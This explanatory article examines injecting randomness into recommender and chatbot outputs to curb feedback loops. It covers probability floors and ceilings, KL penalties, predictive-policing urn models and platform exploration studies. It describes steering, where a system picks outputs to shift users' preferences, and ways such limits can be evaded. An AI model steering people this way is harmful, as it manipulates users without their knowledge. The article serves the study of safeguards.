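# Injecting randomness into AI outputs as a safeguard against feedback-loop harms

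## Feedback loops and the two things randomness can do to them

Many AI systems learn from how people react to them. A recommender system, which picks the videos, songs or products a person sees, records clicks and viewing time and uses them to choose what to show next. Companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings of earlier answers. People can react only to what a system has shown them, so its earlier choices shape the data it learns from. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs change the behaviour or data from which it then learns.

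Feedback loops can turn small tendencies into large ones. One proposed safeguard is to choose part of the output at random instead of according to the system's objective, so that this part isn't selected to steer people in any direction. How much protection this gives depends on the kind and amount of randomness.

### A video feed, step by step

Suppose a viewer likes cooking and football about equally. The feed scores every available video by predicted watch time and recommends the top scorers. If a quirk of the early data puts cooking slightly ahead, cooking fills most of the slots. The company's log of the viewer's behavior then fills up with cooking, because there was little football to click on. When the company retrains the model on that log, cooking's predicted lead grows, and the next round of recommendations contains even less football. This can happen even if the viewer's tastes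 never change.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe retraining of this kind as a sequence of models, each minimizing its error on the data that the previous model brought about. If people respond weakly enough to the model and the error function is well behaved, the sequence settles at a stable point, where the model is the best available fit to the data its own deployment produces. They compare stable points to echo chambers. The logged data are consistent with the model, but a different model that was never deployed might have done better.

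Feedback loops can cause four kinds of harm. Narrowing reduces the range of things a person sees and chooses from. Preference shift changes what the person wants. Homogenization makes different people converge on the same things. A self-fulfilling forecast is a prediction that helps make itself true, as when a feed predicts that a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently, which leads the visitor to click on it. Some forecasts instead make themselves false, as when a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty and drivers fill it.

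*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) gave an early demonstration of homogenization. It simulated communities of 100 users under six recommenders, including one that ordered items at random and an ideal one that knew each user's true utility. The training data were confounded because clicks reflected both what users wanted and what the recommender had placed near the top. When each recommender was trained only once, similar users' choices at first overlapped slightly more than under the ideal recommender, but the excess faded. With retraining at every step, the overlap rose above the ideal recommender's level under all the others except the random one, and it kept rising with no matching gain in utility. Users who did worst tended to be the most homogenized. The simulation held tastes fixed,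 so it only provides evidence about behaviour.

A later paper, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), simulated 24 months of a similar loop on Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records, with eight recommenders. Homogenization depended on the dataset. As users went from ignoring recommendations to relying on them entirely, the average overlap between users more than doubled under three of the recommenders on the Amazon data, while the largest increase on Last.fm was about 15%. Individual diversity fell over time on both datasets, even when none of the choices came from the recommender, so recommendations cannot be the whole cause. In the model, 40% of the candidates for a user's independent choices come from that user's own history, and this habit narrows consumption by itself. A safeguard that acts only on the recommender would not address that narrowing.

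### Steering and how to measure it

Steering means choosing outputs because of the change they will cause in a person's beliefs, preferences or habits. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate it from learning with a short identity. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a candidate to replace it. Let D(φ) and D(θ) be the data that people generate under each, and let Risk(θ, D) be the candidate's average error on data D. The candidate's error once it is running is then

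Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term shrinks when the candidate fits people as they already are, which is learning. The bracketed term shrinks when deployment changes people so that they are easier to predict, which is steering. A company that looks only at the total cannot tell which has happened.

A company's ability to steer its users also depends on its market. *Performative Power* (2022) shows that a firm with little of this ability can do no better than ordinary learning from observed data, and that competition between two firms offering perfect substitutes can reduce the ability to zero. Since competition can also limit steering, randomness is one of several remedies.

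The score that a system optimizes is usually a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for what people really want, such as watch time or a thumbs-up. Optimization pressure is how strongly the system shifts probability towards the highest-scoring outputs. Always showing the top-scoring output applies the maximum pressure. A stochastic policy instead assigns probabilities to the possible outputs and draws one. For ranked lists, *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) treats the policy as a probability distribution over every possible ordering of the items. Measuring how far a policy has shifted the probabilities requires a reference distribution, which gives the probabilities outputs would have without the optimization, for example under an unpersonalized feed or a human editor.

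All of this describes outputs. The effect on the person needs its own measure, and Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose one under the name "bounded influence". It compares a person's expected preferences under the actual policy π with the same person's expected preferences under a baseline policy π₀. If w(t) stands for the preferences at time t, and d for some measure of distance, the gap is

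Δ(t) = d(E[w(t)] under π, E[w(t)] under π₀).

A policy is admissible only if the gaps summed over the whole period stay within a budget B and no single gap exceeds a limit δ.

Suppose w is the weight of gambling videos in a viewer's interests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over four weeks, w is 0.10, 0.15, 0.22 and 0.30 under the feed, and would have been 0.10, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 under the baseline. The gaps are 0, 0.05, 0.11 and 0.18, which sum to 0.34. If the total budget B is 0.5 and the weekly limit δ is 0.15, the feed stays within its budget but fails in the fourth week because that week's gap exceeds δ.

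Kanwal and Tran present δ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it caps the size of the gap, which could open all at once. The formula's use of averages is a more serious problem when the policy is random. If a feed randomly pushes half of its new viewers hard to the political left and half to the right, their average position still matches the baseline, so the measured gap is zero even though the feed has moved everyone. For random policies, it would be safer to measure each person's distance from the baseline and then average those distances.

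The choice of baseline also matters. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, but they leave the baseline, the distance and both limits open. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, had earlier used a feed of random items to approximate roughly how preferences would drift without a recommender. In their simulation, a recommender trained for long-run engagement reached an engagement score of 7.49. The same choices scored −1.09 when judged by the preferences users would have had under the random feed. Adding a penalty for shifting preferences raised the second score to 4.57 and cut engagement to 5.28, a loss of about 30% that Carroll and colleagues call slight. They also designed the simulated users so that shifting their preferences would increase engagement,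 so the size of the effect is weak evidence about real platforms.

### Floors and ceilings

Randomness can do two separate things to a policy. It can set a probability floor, which guarantees every option a minimum chance of selection, so neglected options stay in circulation and the system keeps collecting data about them. It can also set a probability ceiling, which limits how much the system can favor any one option by ensuring that the policy chooses it no more than a fixed number of times as often as the reference distribution would.

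The best-known way to guarantee every option a minimum chance of being shown is epsilon-greedy. It is a simple method of exploration, which means showing options the system is unsure about to learn from the reactions. With probability epsilon, the policy picks uniformly at random from everything available; otherwise it picks the top scorer. With 1,000 videos and epsilon = 0.1, each video has at least a 0.1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, chance of being shown. That is enough to correct some mistakes, since a large platform whose model has underrated football will eventually collect evidence of the error.

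The top-scoring video appears with probability 0.9 + 0.0001, or about 90% of the time. Suppose this video is harmful and the reference distribution shows all 1,000 videos equally often, each with probability 0.001. Epsilon-greedy then shows the harmful video 900 times as often as the reference would. A ceiling of 10 on this ratio would limit the video's probability to 10 × 0.001, or 1%. To meet the same ceiling with epsilon-greedy, a platform would have to raise epsilon to about 0.991 and give up nearly all personalization.

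Under a ceiling of 10, the policy with the best average score shows each of the 100 top-scoring videos 1% of the time and never shows the other 900. Quantilizers, agents that draw at random from the top fraction of a reference distribution, get their guarantee from this kind of ceiling. The policy has no floor, so the model gets no new data about the 900 videos it never shows. To have both a ceiling and a floor, a platform can draw from the top 100 nine times in ten and from the full catalogue one time in ten.

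The protection depends on the reference distribution. If a human editor would have shown the harmful video 5% of the time, a ceiling of 10 times the reference allows 50%. Near-copies also weaken the protection, because fifty versions of one harmful video, each held to 1%, can fill half the feed. The reference also has to stay outside the feedback loop. A platform that re-estimated it each month from its own recent output could multiply a video's share by ten each time, from 0.1% to 1%, then 10%, then the entire feed, without breaking the rule.

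### Why the scores must have limits

Many systems randomize more smoothly than this, by drawing option a with probability proportional to b(a)exp(u(a)/T), where b(a) is the reference probability and u(a) is the score. Lowering T gives the scores more weight, which shifts the policy from close to the reference toward the top-scoring options. Chatbots choose words by a similar rule, with T as the "temperature" setting. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), which studies choosing among several chatbot answers, calls the result a tilted policy and assumes that rewards are bounded.

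The bound is what produces a ceiling. Dividing the policy's probability by the reference probability gives

P(a)/b(a) = exp(u(a)/T) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(u/T) over the reference distribution. If every score lies between m and M, the numerator is at most exp(M/T) and Z is at least exp(m/T). The ratio therefore cannot exceed exp((M − m)/T). By the same reasoning it cannot fall below exp(−(M − m)/T), so bounded scores give a floor too, relative to the reference.

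The guarantee can still be too loose to be useful. With scores from 0 to 1, guaranteeing a ratio of at most 10 requires T of at least 0.43. At T = 0.1, the ceiling is about 22,000. An option with reference probability 0.001 becomes certain at a ratio of 1,000, so that ceiling doesn't limit it.

If the scores are unbounded, no setting of T sets an advance limit on one option's share of the draws. For example, if T = 1 and every other option scores 0, an option with reference probability 0.001 and a score of 9.1 gets 90% of the draws, and a higher score would give it more. An error in the proxy that inflates an option's score raises its share just as real merit would.

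In training chatbots, developers often try to restrain this with a penalty on the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of P(a)/b(a) over the policy's own choices. Because it is an average, it does not cap the largest ratio. Raising one option from 0.1% to 5.1%, and scaling the others down to make room, gives a KL divergence of only about 0.15, though the option becomes 51 times as likely. Spreading all the probability evenly over the better half of the options gives 0.69, though it at most doubles any option's probability. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors in the score, meaning errors whose extreme values are not rare enough. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) also proves that the penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimization. It proposes the chi-squared divergence instead,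 which is still an average but penalizes large ratios much more heavily.

### What repetition does to a limit

A ceiling on an option's probability applies to a single draw, but people use feeds and chatbots many times. If a harmful option has probability p on each turn and the draws are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n turns is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per turn, this is about 63% over 100 turns.

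Language models show the same pattern. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that one model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of harmful test requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can therefore look safe in a small trial and still fail once it handles billions of requests.

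Whether the ceiling has failed in such a case depends on how the harm builds up. Over 100 turns, the reference distribution would show the harmful video 0.1 times on average, and the policy with a ceiling of 10 would show it once. If each showing does a fixed amount of damage, the expected total is ten times the reference, which the ceiling allows. But steering often works through accumulation. Suppose one or two showings do nothing and three change the viewer's mind. The chance of three or more showings in 100 turns is about 0.015% under the reference and about 7.9% under the ceiling, more than 500 times as high. A per-turn ceiling of 10 therefore does not keep the probability of what happens to a person over months within ten times the reference, and a designer who cares about the longer period has to set the limit over that period.

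### Randomness and variety

Randomness and variety are different properties of output, though they are easy to confuse. A feed can guarantee at least five topics in every ten videos with a fixed rule that allows at most two videos per topic. This rule involves no chance, so the same viewer with the same history gets the same ten videos, and if the top-scoring video is harmful, it appears first every time. A random draw from a catalogue that is 95% cooking videos will mostly produce cooking videos. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) lists diversity as one possible use of randomized ranking, alongside exploring which items people click and collecting less biased feedback.

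Fixed rules are sometimes the better safeguard. A platform could rotate through its 100 top-scoring videos, showing each exactly once per 100 turns. That gives each video the same 1% share as the ceiling above and rules out a third showing entirely. But rotation doesn't fix the timing, so a system that controls the order can hold a video back until the viewer is most susceptible to it. An independent random draw removes that choice.

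Randomness also helps correct the data. When the platform knows the probability with which it showed each item, it can partly undo the confounding by giving more weight to reactions to rarely shown items. Chaney and colleagues found in preliminary tests that weighting methods could raise utility and reduce homogenization at once. Noise can also be added when data are collected. In randomized response, for example, people's reports are sometimes deliberately false so that the data reveal less about each individual.

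### What the randomness limits and what it costs

Evaluating any proposal of this kind requires knowing what the randomness limits and how much it reduces helpfulness and predictability. The randomness could limit the chance of a particular output, the information the system gathers, or the change in the person. Limiting the chance of a particular output does not automatically limit the change in the person.

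The 1,000-video example shows that how much randomness lowers the average proxy score depends on how the scores are distributed. The table gives the average proxy score in two situations. In the first, scores run evenly from 1 down to 0. In the second, one video scores 1 and all the others score 0.2, as might happen when someone searches for a specific clip. The matching-draws column gives the chance that two identical requests get the same result, a simple measure of predictability.

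| Policy | Chance of top scorer | Chance of each video outside the top 100 | Two draws match | Average score, even spread | Average score, one standout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the top scorer | 100% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Epsilon-greedy, epsilon = 0.1 | 90% | 0.01% | 81% | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Ceiling of 10, top 100 equally | 1% | 0 | 1% | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Nine draws in ten from the top 100, one from all | 0.9% | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.91 | 0.21 |

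When scores are evenly spread, the ceiling loses no more value than epsilon-greedy and cuts the harmful video's share from 90% to 1%. That looks like a good tradeoff for entertainment, where many videos would do about equally well. When one video scores far above the rest, the ceiling loses most of the value, and the person searching for a clip almost never gets it. The ceiling depends only on the reference probabilities, so it limits a correct answer as much as a harmful one.

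## Models in which random choices still run away

A system can choose at random and still drive a feedback loop, because the loop can change the probability of each choice. In predictive policing, for example, software forecasts where crime will occur, police patrol those places, and the crimes they discover become data for the next forecast. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modeled this loop as an urn of colored balls and proved that a random patrol rule can end up sending nearly every patrol to one district.

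### The patrol urn

Suppose one officer patrols either district A or district B each day. The urn holds one ball for every recorded incident, colored by district. Each morning the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of that color. The officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues define the goal as patrolling in proportion to crime, which here means sending the officer to B on 0.11/(0.10 + 0.11), or 52.4%, of days.

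Let x be B's share of the balls. On any day, the chance of adding a B ball is 0.11x and the chance of adding an A ball is 0.10(1 − x). B's expected share of new balls is therefore

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x)).

At x = 0.5 this equals 52.4%, which is correct. But the new balls raise x, and once x reaches 0.524, B's share of new balls is 54.8%. At every x between 0 and 1, B's share of the new balls is larger than its share of the old ones, so x tends to keep rising. B's lead counts twice, once because B has slightly more crime and again because more patrols are there to discover it. Ensign and colleagues prove that x approaches 1 with probability 1.

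If the two districts had equal crime rates, the share would have no systematic tendency to rise or fall, but early luck would still affect it permanently. Starting from ten balls of each color, the share settles at a random value with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points around one half, so the department would keep treating two identical districts differently.

The proof describes the limit, and with rates this close, B's share approaches it very slowly. If A and B start with ten balls each, B's share typically reaches only about 57% after ten years of daily patrols. Each new ball changes the share less as the urn fills up, so reaching 90% would take more than 300 billion B balls.

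A system that forgets old records moves much faster. If every ball has a 1% chance of disappearing each day, and the department runs enough patrols for luck to average out, B's share goes from 50% to 90% in a little over six years. Ensign and colleagues used this rate to simulate two districts of Oakland, California, which had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents per day. Patrols proportional to incidents would have sent 56.7% of officers to the first district, but its share went to 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

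### Discarding discoveries at random

The repair changes which discoveries enter the urn but still assigns patrols by lottery. After each discovery, the department draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball is the other district's color. As a result, 90% of discoveries go unrecorded in a district that receives 90% of patrols, compared with 10% in a district that receives 10%.

The chance of adding a B ball is now x × 0.11 × (1 − x), and the chance of adding an A ball is (1 − x) × 0.10 × x. Both contain the factor x(1 − x), which cancels when we compare them. B's share of new balls is 0.11/0.21, or 52.4%, whatever the urn holds, so B's share of the urn settles there too.

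The drawback is that the department throws away about half of its discoveries near the settling point. If B started with 90% of the balls, the department would throw away about 83% at first, so a badly skewed urn would correct itself slowly. A department could instead keep every discovery and weight it by one over the probability of patrolling that district. Survey statisticians use the same method, called Horvitz–Thompson estimation, when some people are more likely than others to enter a sample. Neither version works for a district that patrols have no chance of visiting.

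Information from outside the loop, such as crimes that residents report whether or not an officer is nearby, also weakens the feedback. A department could send a fixed fraction of patrols by coin flip, regardless of the crime records. For each option, the table uses the urn's equations to calculate the long-run share of patrols that go to the district with more crime.

| Rule | Rates of 0.11 and 0.10 | Oakland rates of 3.69 and 2.82 |
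|---|---|---|
| Patrols in proportion to crime (the goal) | 52% | 57% |
| Urn with discoveries only | 100% | 100% |
| Same urn, one patrol in ten by coin flip | 68% | 82% |
| Urn with reports at 1% of the weight | 91% | 97% |
| Urn with reports at 10% of the weight | 62% | 78% |
| Urn with reports at 50% of the weight | 54% | 60% |
| Urn with random discarding | 52% | 57% |

The coin flips help because their probabilities stay fixed while the urn changes. They act as a probability floor, and the runaway stops well short of 100% but still overshoots the goal. Reports do better at high weights, but the calculation assumes residents of both districts report crime at its true rate.

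Ensign and colleagues also tested the repair on PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles and other US cities have used. In 300 simulated one-year runs, the program's forecasts swung widely and did not settle at the true crime shares. With the random discarding, they fluctuated around the true shares but remained noisy.

### Tests on police records

Later researchers have disagreed about how well this describes real policing. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reviews several replies. Brantingham, Mohler and colleagues ran a randomized trial in which software chose the 20 patrol hot spots on some days and human analysts chose them on others. They found no significant difference between the two in arrests by race. But the trial did not measure where patrols would concentrate after long use,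 so it provides little evidence about the loop. Chapman and colleagues simulated PredPol on crimes scattered at random. Clear hot spots formed within 48 days when discoveries fed back into the program, and none formed when they removed the feedback.

Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá and found that forecasts based only on victims' reports still neglected districts where victims report less. That weakens the case for relying on reports as the remedy.

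Semsar and colleagues ran their own simulation on Baltimore crime records, covering 300 days from January 2019. They compared PredPol with hot-spot mapping, an older method that sends police where recorded crimes cluster. They tested eight settings, varying the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents' reports entered the data. Under PredPol, the distribution of police across neighborhoods became more unequal in all eight. Under hot-spot mapping, it became more unequal in six settings when the map used the latest month of records, and in three when it used a longer history. PredPol was still fairer and more accurate on average over the 300 days, although its inequality generally grew faster.

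The racial gap did not widen steadily, and in some settings it narrowed for a while as new crimes and reports drew police elsewhere. When the simulation used all types of crime, PredPol mostly trended toward heavier policing of White neighborhoods, contrary to expectations from earlier work on Oakland.

These results support the existence of the loop but not the urn model's steady convergence on a single district. They are also limited because the simulation treats recorded crime as all crime and assumes that patrols deter no one. It did not test the random discarding.

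### When the viewer's interests drift

The urn model holds crime rates fixed and changes only the records. A recommender may also change the person it learns from. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) represents a viewer's interest in each item a by a number μ(a), which is positive if the viewer likes the item and negative if not. Drift is the distance between the viewer's current and initial interests across all items. Interests are "weakly degenerate" if drift eventually exceeds any given bound, even if it sometimes falls back. They are "strongly degenerate" if drift eventually exceeds any given bound and stays above it.

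Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, use the strong version as their definition of a feedback loop. Their viewer clicks on a displayed item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), and interest in the item then changes as follows:

- If the viewer clicks, μ rises by δ.
- If the viewer sees the item and does not click, μ falls by δ.
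- If the feed does not show the item, μ stays the same.

The step δ is a random number between 0 and 0.01, so it averages 0.005. At μ = 1 the viewer clicks 73% of the time, and interest rises by about 0.0023 per showing on average. At μ = −1 it falls by the same amount. Zero is a tipping point, so the viewer ends up either loving or hating an item that keeps appearing.

Khritankov and Pilkevich ran this model for 2,000 steps with four ways of choosing items. One was Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible click rate for each item from the evidence so far and shows the items with the highest draws. The others were epsilon-greedy with epsilon = 0.1, an optimal policy that knew the viewer's true interests, and a policy that chose entirely at random. Interests drifted under all four, though much more slowly under the random policy.

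Formulas from Jiang and colleagues give a rough sense of how much more slowly interests run away under a random feed. With 100 items and five slots, a random feed shows each item in one step out of 20, so in the long run interest in any one item moves at a twentieth of the speed it would if the item appeared every time. But the random feed moves all 100 interests, while a feed that always picks the favorites moves only five. If all items have equal step sizes, the total distance grows at about 22% of the favorites-only rate. The viewer's interests still run away, even though the random feed has no objective and isn't steering anyone, because the tendency is in the viewer.

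A little randomness can even make drift worse. Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the scores of a recommender that had exact information about the viewer's interests. Small amounts of noise sped up the drift, because the viewer was shown, by chance, items they would come to like faster than their original favorites. More noise slowed the drift again.

### Noise in the viewer and noise in the feed

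The noise in that experiment affects what the feed shows. Khritankov and Pilkevich mostly study noise in the viewer, whose interest in an item may vary from moment to moment for reasons unrelated to the feed. They first show that this noise does not stop the drift, as long as it is bounded and averages zero. They prove this for a feed that keeps showing the same items.

Suppose a viewer's average interest is 1, but a random amount between −3 and 3 is added to it on each occasion. The chance of a click falls from 73% to about 65%. This is still above one half, so interest still tends to rise, but about a third more slowly than without the randomness.

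Their second result concerns resets. At each step, with probability q, the viewer loses some or all of the accumulated interest, perhaps because the topic has become boring or something else has come up. If s is the fraction of interest that survives a reset, average interest stays below

0.005 × (1/((1 − s)q) − 1).

For complete resets (s = 0) with q = 0.01, the bound is 0.005 × 99, or 0.495, because an average of 99 steps have passed since the last reset. Interest averages zero just after a reset, and each step adds at most 0.005 on average. A viewer with an interest of 0.495 clicks about 62% of the time. The bound held in simulations of 5,000 steps under all four policies.

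Resets have to be fairly frequent to help. At q = 0.001 the bound rises to about 5, where the viewer would click more than 99% of the time. The bound also applies only to the average. With q = 0.01, about one viewer in 150 will have gone at least 500 steps without a reset, long enough for interest to rise by about 2.5.

Khritankov and Pilkevich show that some random events can keep a feedback loop from running away, but these events happen to the viewer, and a platform can't produce them by randomizing its feed. Erasing a viewer's profile resets the platform's estimate of the viewer's interests but doesn't change the interests themselves. The closest a platform can come is to withdraw an item from its catalog, which ends the viewer's exposure to it.

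### Facebook's model of preference amplification

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues at Harvard and Facebook objected that Jiang and colleagues treat items as unrelated, whereas real recommenders use a reaction to one item to predict reactions to similar ones. Their own model describes the viewer by a list of numbers u and each item by a list x. An item's score is the product of the two, which is high when the item's features match the viewer's estimated tastes. The feed draws an item with probability proportional to exp(β × score). Chatbots use the same kind of tilted policy, with 1/T in place of β, so a low β gives a more random feed.

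The viewer's true probability of liking an item is always slightly more extreme than the system's estimate, higher for items with positive scores and lower for items with negative ones. Each time the system updates its estimate to match, the true probability becomes a bit more extreme. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the only fixed point is a viewer who is indifferent to everything. From any other starting point, the expected update makes u longer at every step, which means the viewer's preferences grow stronger.

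The proof requires the items to be varied enough and every item to have a positive chance of selection. A feed with a probability floor and a feed that chooses uniformly at random both meet the second condition. In this model, a floor therefore cannot prevent amplification.

In simulations, more random feeds took longer to concentrate on items that matched the viewer's initial tastes. Under these feeds, the viewer's preferences grew faster on two artificial catalogs but more slowly on real movie and music ratings.

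Kalimeris and colleagues also tried several remedies. When they removed objectionable items from the catalog, cutting their share from 1% to as little as 0.1%, the chance of showing one to an interested viewer still kept rising. Making the system learn more slowly from each reaction worked better and kept the feed more varied. In a three-week live test with about 37,000 users in each group, Facebook cut the scores of borderline-nudity videos to a tenth for users who had been seeing a lot of them. These users saw progressively fewer such videos than the control group, and their interactions with content rose by up to 2%. The test supports reducing specific content for specific people, but it did not randomize what each person saw or measure whether anyone's tastes had changed.

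### Correcting the loop in training

A platform can also leave its feed as it is and correct for the loop when it trains the model. In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) note that because a fully random feed's choices would not depend on past data, it would break the loop but make the recommendations useless. They propose estimating how a viewer would react to an item if the platform had shown it regardless of the model's prediction.

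The basic method, like the weighting version of the police repair, weights each observation by the inverse of the probability that the platform would show that item, given its model at the time. The weighted data then resemble data from a random feed.

This needs randomness in the data. If the platform never shows a certain item to a certain viewer, no weight can make up for the missing reaction. Krauth and colleagues first require that every combination of items and viewers have some chance of occurring at every step. To allow for platforms that never recommend the same item twice, they then require only that each viewer have some chance of seeing each item at some point. A feed that always shows the highest-scoring items generally won't meet even this weaker condition.

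The amount of randomness also matters. In the earlier epsilon-greedy example with 1,000 videos, the weights are about 1.1 for the top video and 10,000 for each of the others, so one accidental click on an obscure video counts as much as 9,000 clicks on the top one. The estimate is right on average but may be very noisy. In one of Krauth and colleagues' tests, the feed made each of the 100 top-ranked items only ten times as likely to appear as each of the other 900, which kept the weights within a narrow range. The correction reduced the mean squared error of the predictions in that test from 2.00 to 1.82, compared with 1.90 for the best earlier method.

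The effect on homogenization was less consistent. In a simulation based on real movie ratings, the correction made the recommendations to different users less alike. In another, based on Chaney and colleagues' simulation, both the correction and training on randomly collected data made recommendations more alike. Krauth and colleagues conclude that something other than feedback can make recommendations converge.

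The main theorem also assumes that a viewer's reaction to an item stays the same over time. This assumption fits a loop that distorts only the records, like the patrol urn. If the viewer's interests drift as Jiang and colleagues describe, perfectly corrected data would only give the platform a more accurate picture of the drift. In their simulations, recommenders given the viewer's exact interests drove those interests to extremes faster than recommenders that had to learn them from clicks.

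### How much depends on the assumptions

The drift models rely heavily on the rule that liking leads to more liking. Jiang and colleagues describe a case without this rule, in which interest follows μ(t+1) = (1 + k)μ(t) + b. When k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k no matter how often the item appears. For example, if each showing removes a tenth of the current interest and adds 0.05, interest settles at 0.5. People who tire of what they see too often would fit this case better.

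In their simulation, Jiang and colleagues drew a step size for each item from between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half of the items a click lowers interest and a missed click raises it. They state that interest in every item goes to infinity, but this follows only for items with positive steps. With a negative step, interest keeps returning toward zero.

The assumption of a fixed catalog also matters. If a feed has five slots and its catalog grows slower than linearly with time, the average number of showings per item rises without limit. If the catalog grows at least linearly, a platform can stop the drift by capping how often a viewer sees each item. New items help only if the feed shows them. Over 10,000 simulated steps, a random feed stopped drifting when the catalog grew with the square root of time, while Thompson sampling needed linear growth. A feed that always chose the viewer's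 current favorites kept drifting at every growth rate that Jiang and colleagues tried.

Most of these models also follow a single viewer. The Amazon and Last.fm simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues have many users, who affect one another through popularity and shared training data. When these users follow a recommendation, they pick at random from a list of 20 items, with higher-scoring items more likely to be picked. This affects the data in the same way as a randomized feed restricted to 20 items. Purchases still became concentrated. The Gini coefficient of item popularity is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when a single item takes all sales. In the Amazon simulation, it was 0.71 after two years without recommendations and 0.95 when users relied entirely on one of the recommenders.

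The growth in concentration slowed over the two years and appeared to be leveling off. Some of that slowing is built into the measure, since a Gini coefficient cannot exceed 1, whereas interest in the single-viewer models has no upper limit. The simulation also has no rule that makes users like an item more each time they click on it, so it doesn't test whether their tastes run away. It does show that a loop can concentrate demand when people choose partly at random.

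## Exploratory recommendations on video platforms

Video platforms already use some randomness in their feeds, mostly to learn about videos that few people have watched. A new upload has no viewing record, so a model trained on past viewing tends to rank it low. If nobody sees it, it never builds a record and its rank stays low. Exploration shows such videos to some people despite their low scores. Google and Facebook have measured the effects on very large feeds. Their results also show a problem with using exploration as a safeguard, which is that people's reactions to exploratory videos help the recommender target its recommendations more accurately.

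### How platforms choose exploratory videos

A large recommender uses several programs to select candidates from the full catalog, scores a few hundred of them with a ranking model, and then arranges the highest-scoring videos on the page. To explore, a platform can reserve some positions on the page for new or rarely seen videos. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google system in which new videos compete for exploratory showings only with one another.

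Giving every new video the same number of showings would come closest to a probability floor, but it wastes many of them. Some videos would find an audience anyway, and others won't find one however often the platform shows them. Some promising videos also need more than an equal share. Suppose a platform has 100 million exploratory showings for 1 million new videos, and a promising video needs 500 showings before the main recommender can place it. An equal split gives each video only 100. Giving 500 showings each to 200,000 videos would work better, if the platform chooses them well.

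Google's system therefore predicts how likely each video is to become "discoverable" at different levels of exploratory traffic. A video is discoverable if the main recommender later shows it at least a set number of times. Videos with very good prospects get only as many exploratory showings as they need, and videos with moderate prospects get the maximum. Videos with poor prospects get showings in proportion to how well viewers respond, partly in case the prediction is wrong.

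Other systems rank videos by the random draws of Thompson sampling, so uncertain videos sometimes rank above videos with better average scores. Suppose a platform estimates that viewers finish video A 60% of the time, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and video B 50% of the time, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the draws follow normal distributions, B ranks above A about 16% of the time. If B's standard deviation falls to 2 points and its estimate stays at 50%, B ranks above A about twice in 10,000 draws. Thompson sampling therefore doesn't guarantee a useful minimum of exposure for a video that the platform confidently rates as mediocre.

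Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *From Waste to Discovery*, tested random candidates in the video feed of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app. They wanted to show people more videos from "discovery" categories, which are categories that had not appeared in a user's feed for 15 days. When they added randomly selected discovery videos to the candidate pool, the number of newly encountered categories rose by 0.12% and total video views fell by 0.17%, but neither change was statistically significant. They then tried discovery videos that the ranking model had scored highly in the previous 30 days but that were never shown for lack of space. Newly encountered categories rose by 3.47%, with no loss of views.

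Fan and colleagues trace the failure of random candidates to the ranking model, which overestimates interest in unfamiliar categories. Its predictions exceeded actual clicks by 4% for familiar categories, 15% for discovery categories and 24% for discovery videos that had received a boost. The test randomized nominations, but the random candidates still had to get past the ranking model before anyone saw them, so it provides little evidence about reserving slots for random videos. The more successful method also gives the platform little information about videos that the ranking model wrongly scores low, and a floor is supposed to correct those mistakes.

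Platforms fill exploratory slots largely by prediction, so the exploratory share of a feed overstates how much of it is free from optimization. If 6% of a feed is exploratory but the platform picks those videos because they resemble what the viewer already likes, much less than 6% is random.

### Google's three-month study

To judge whether exploration was worthwhile, Google first had to find a way to measure its benefits. Companies usually test a change to a recommender with an A/B test, which randomly assigns viewers to the old version or the new one. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains why such tests tend to find no benefit from exploration, or even a loss. Only the viewers who get exploratory videos are worse off in the short term. But once their reactions show that a new video is good, the recommender can offer it to viewers in the other group too,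 so both groups benefit.

The small size of most tests makes this worse. Suppose exploration across the whole platform would give each new video 100 showings. A test on 5% of viewers gives each video only five, which is too few to change its prospects.

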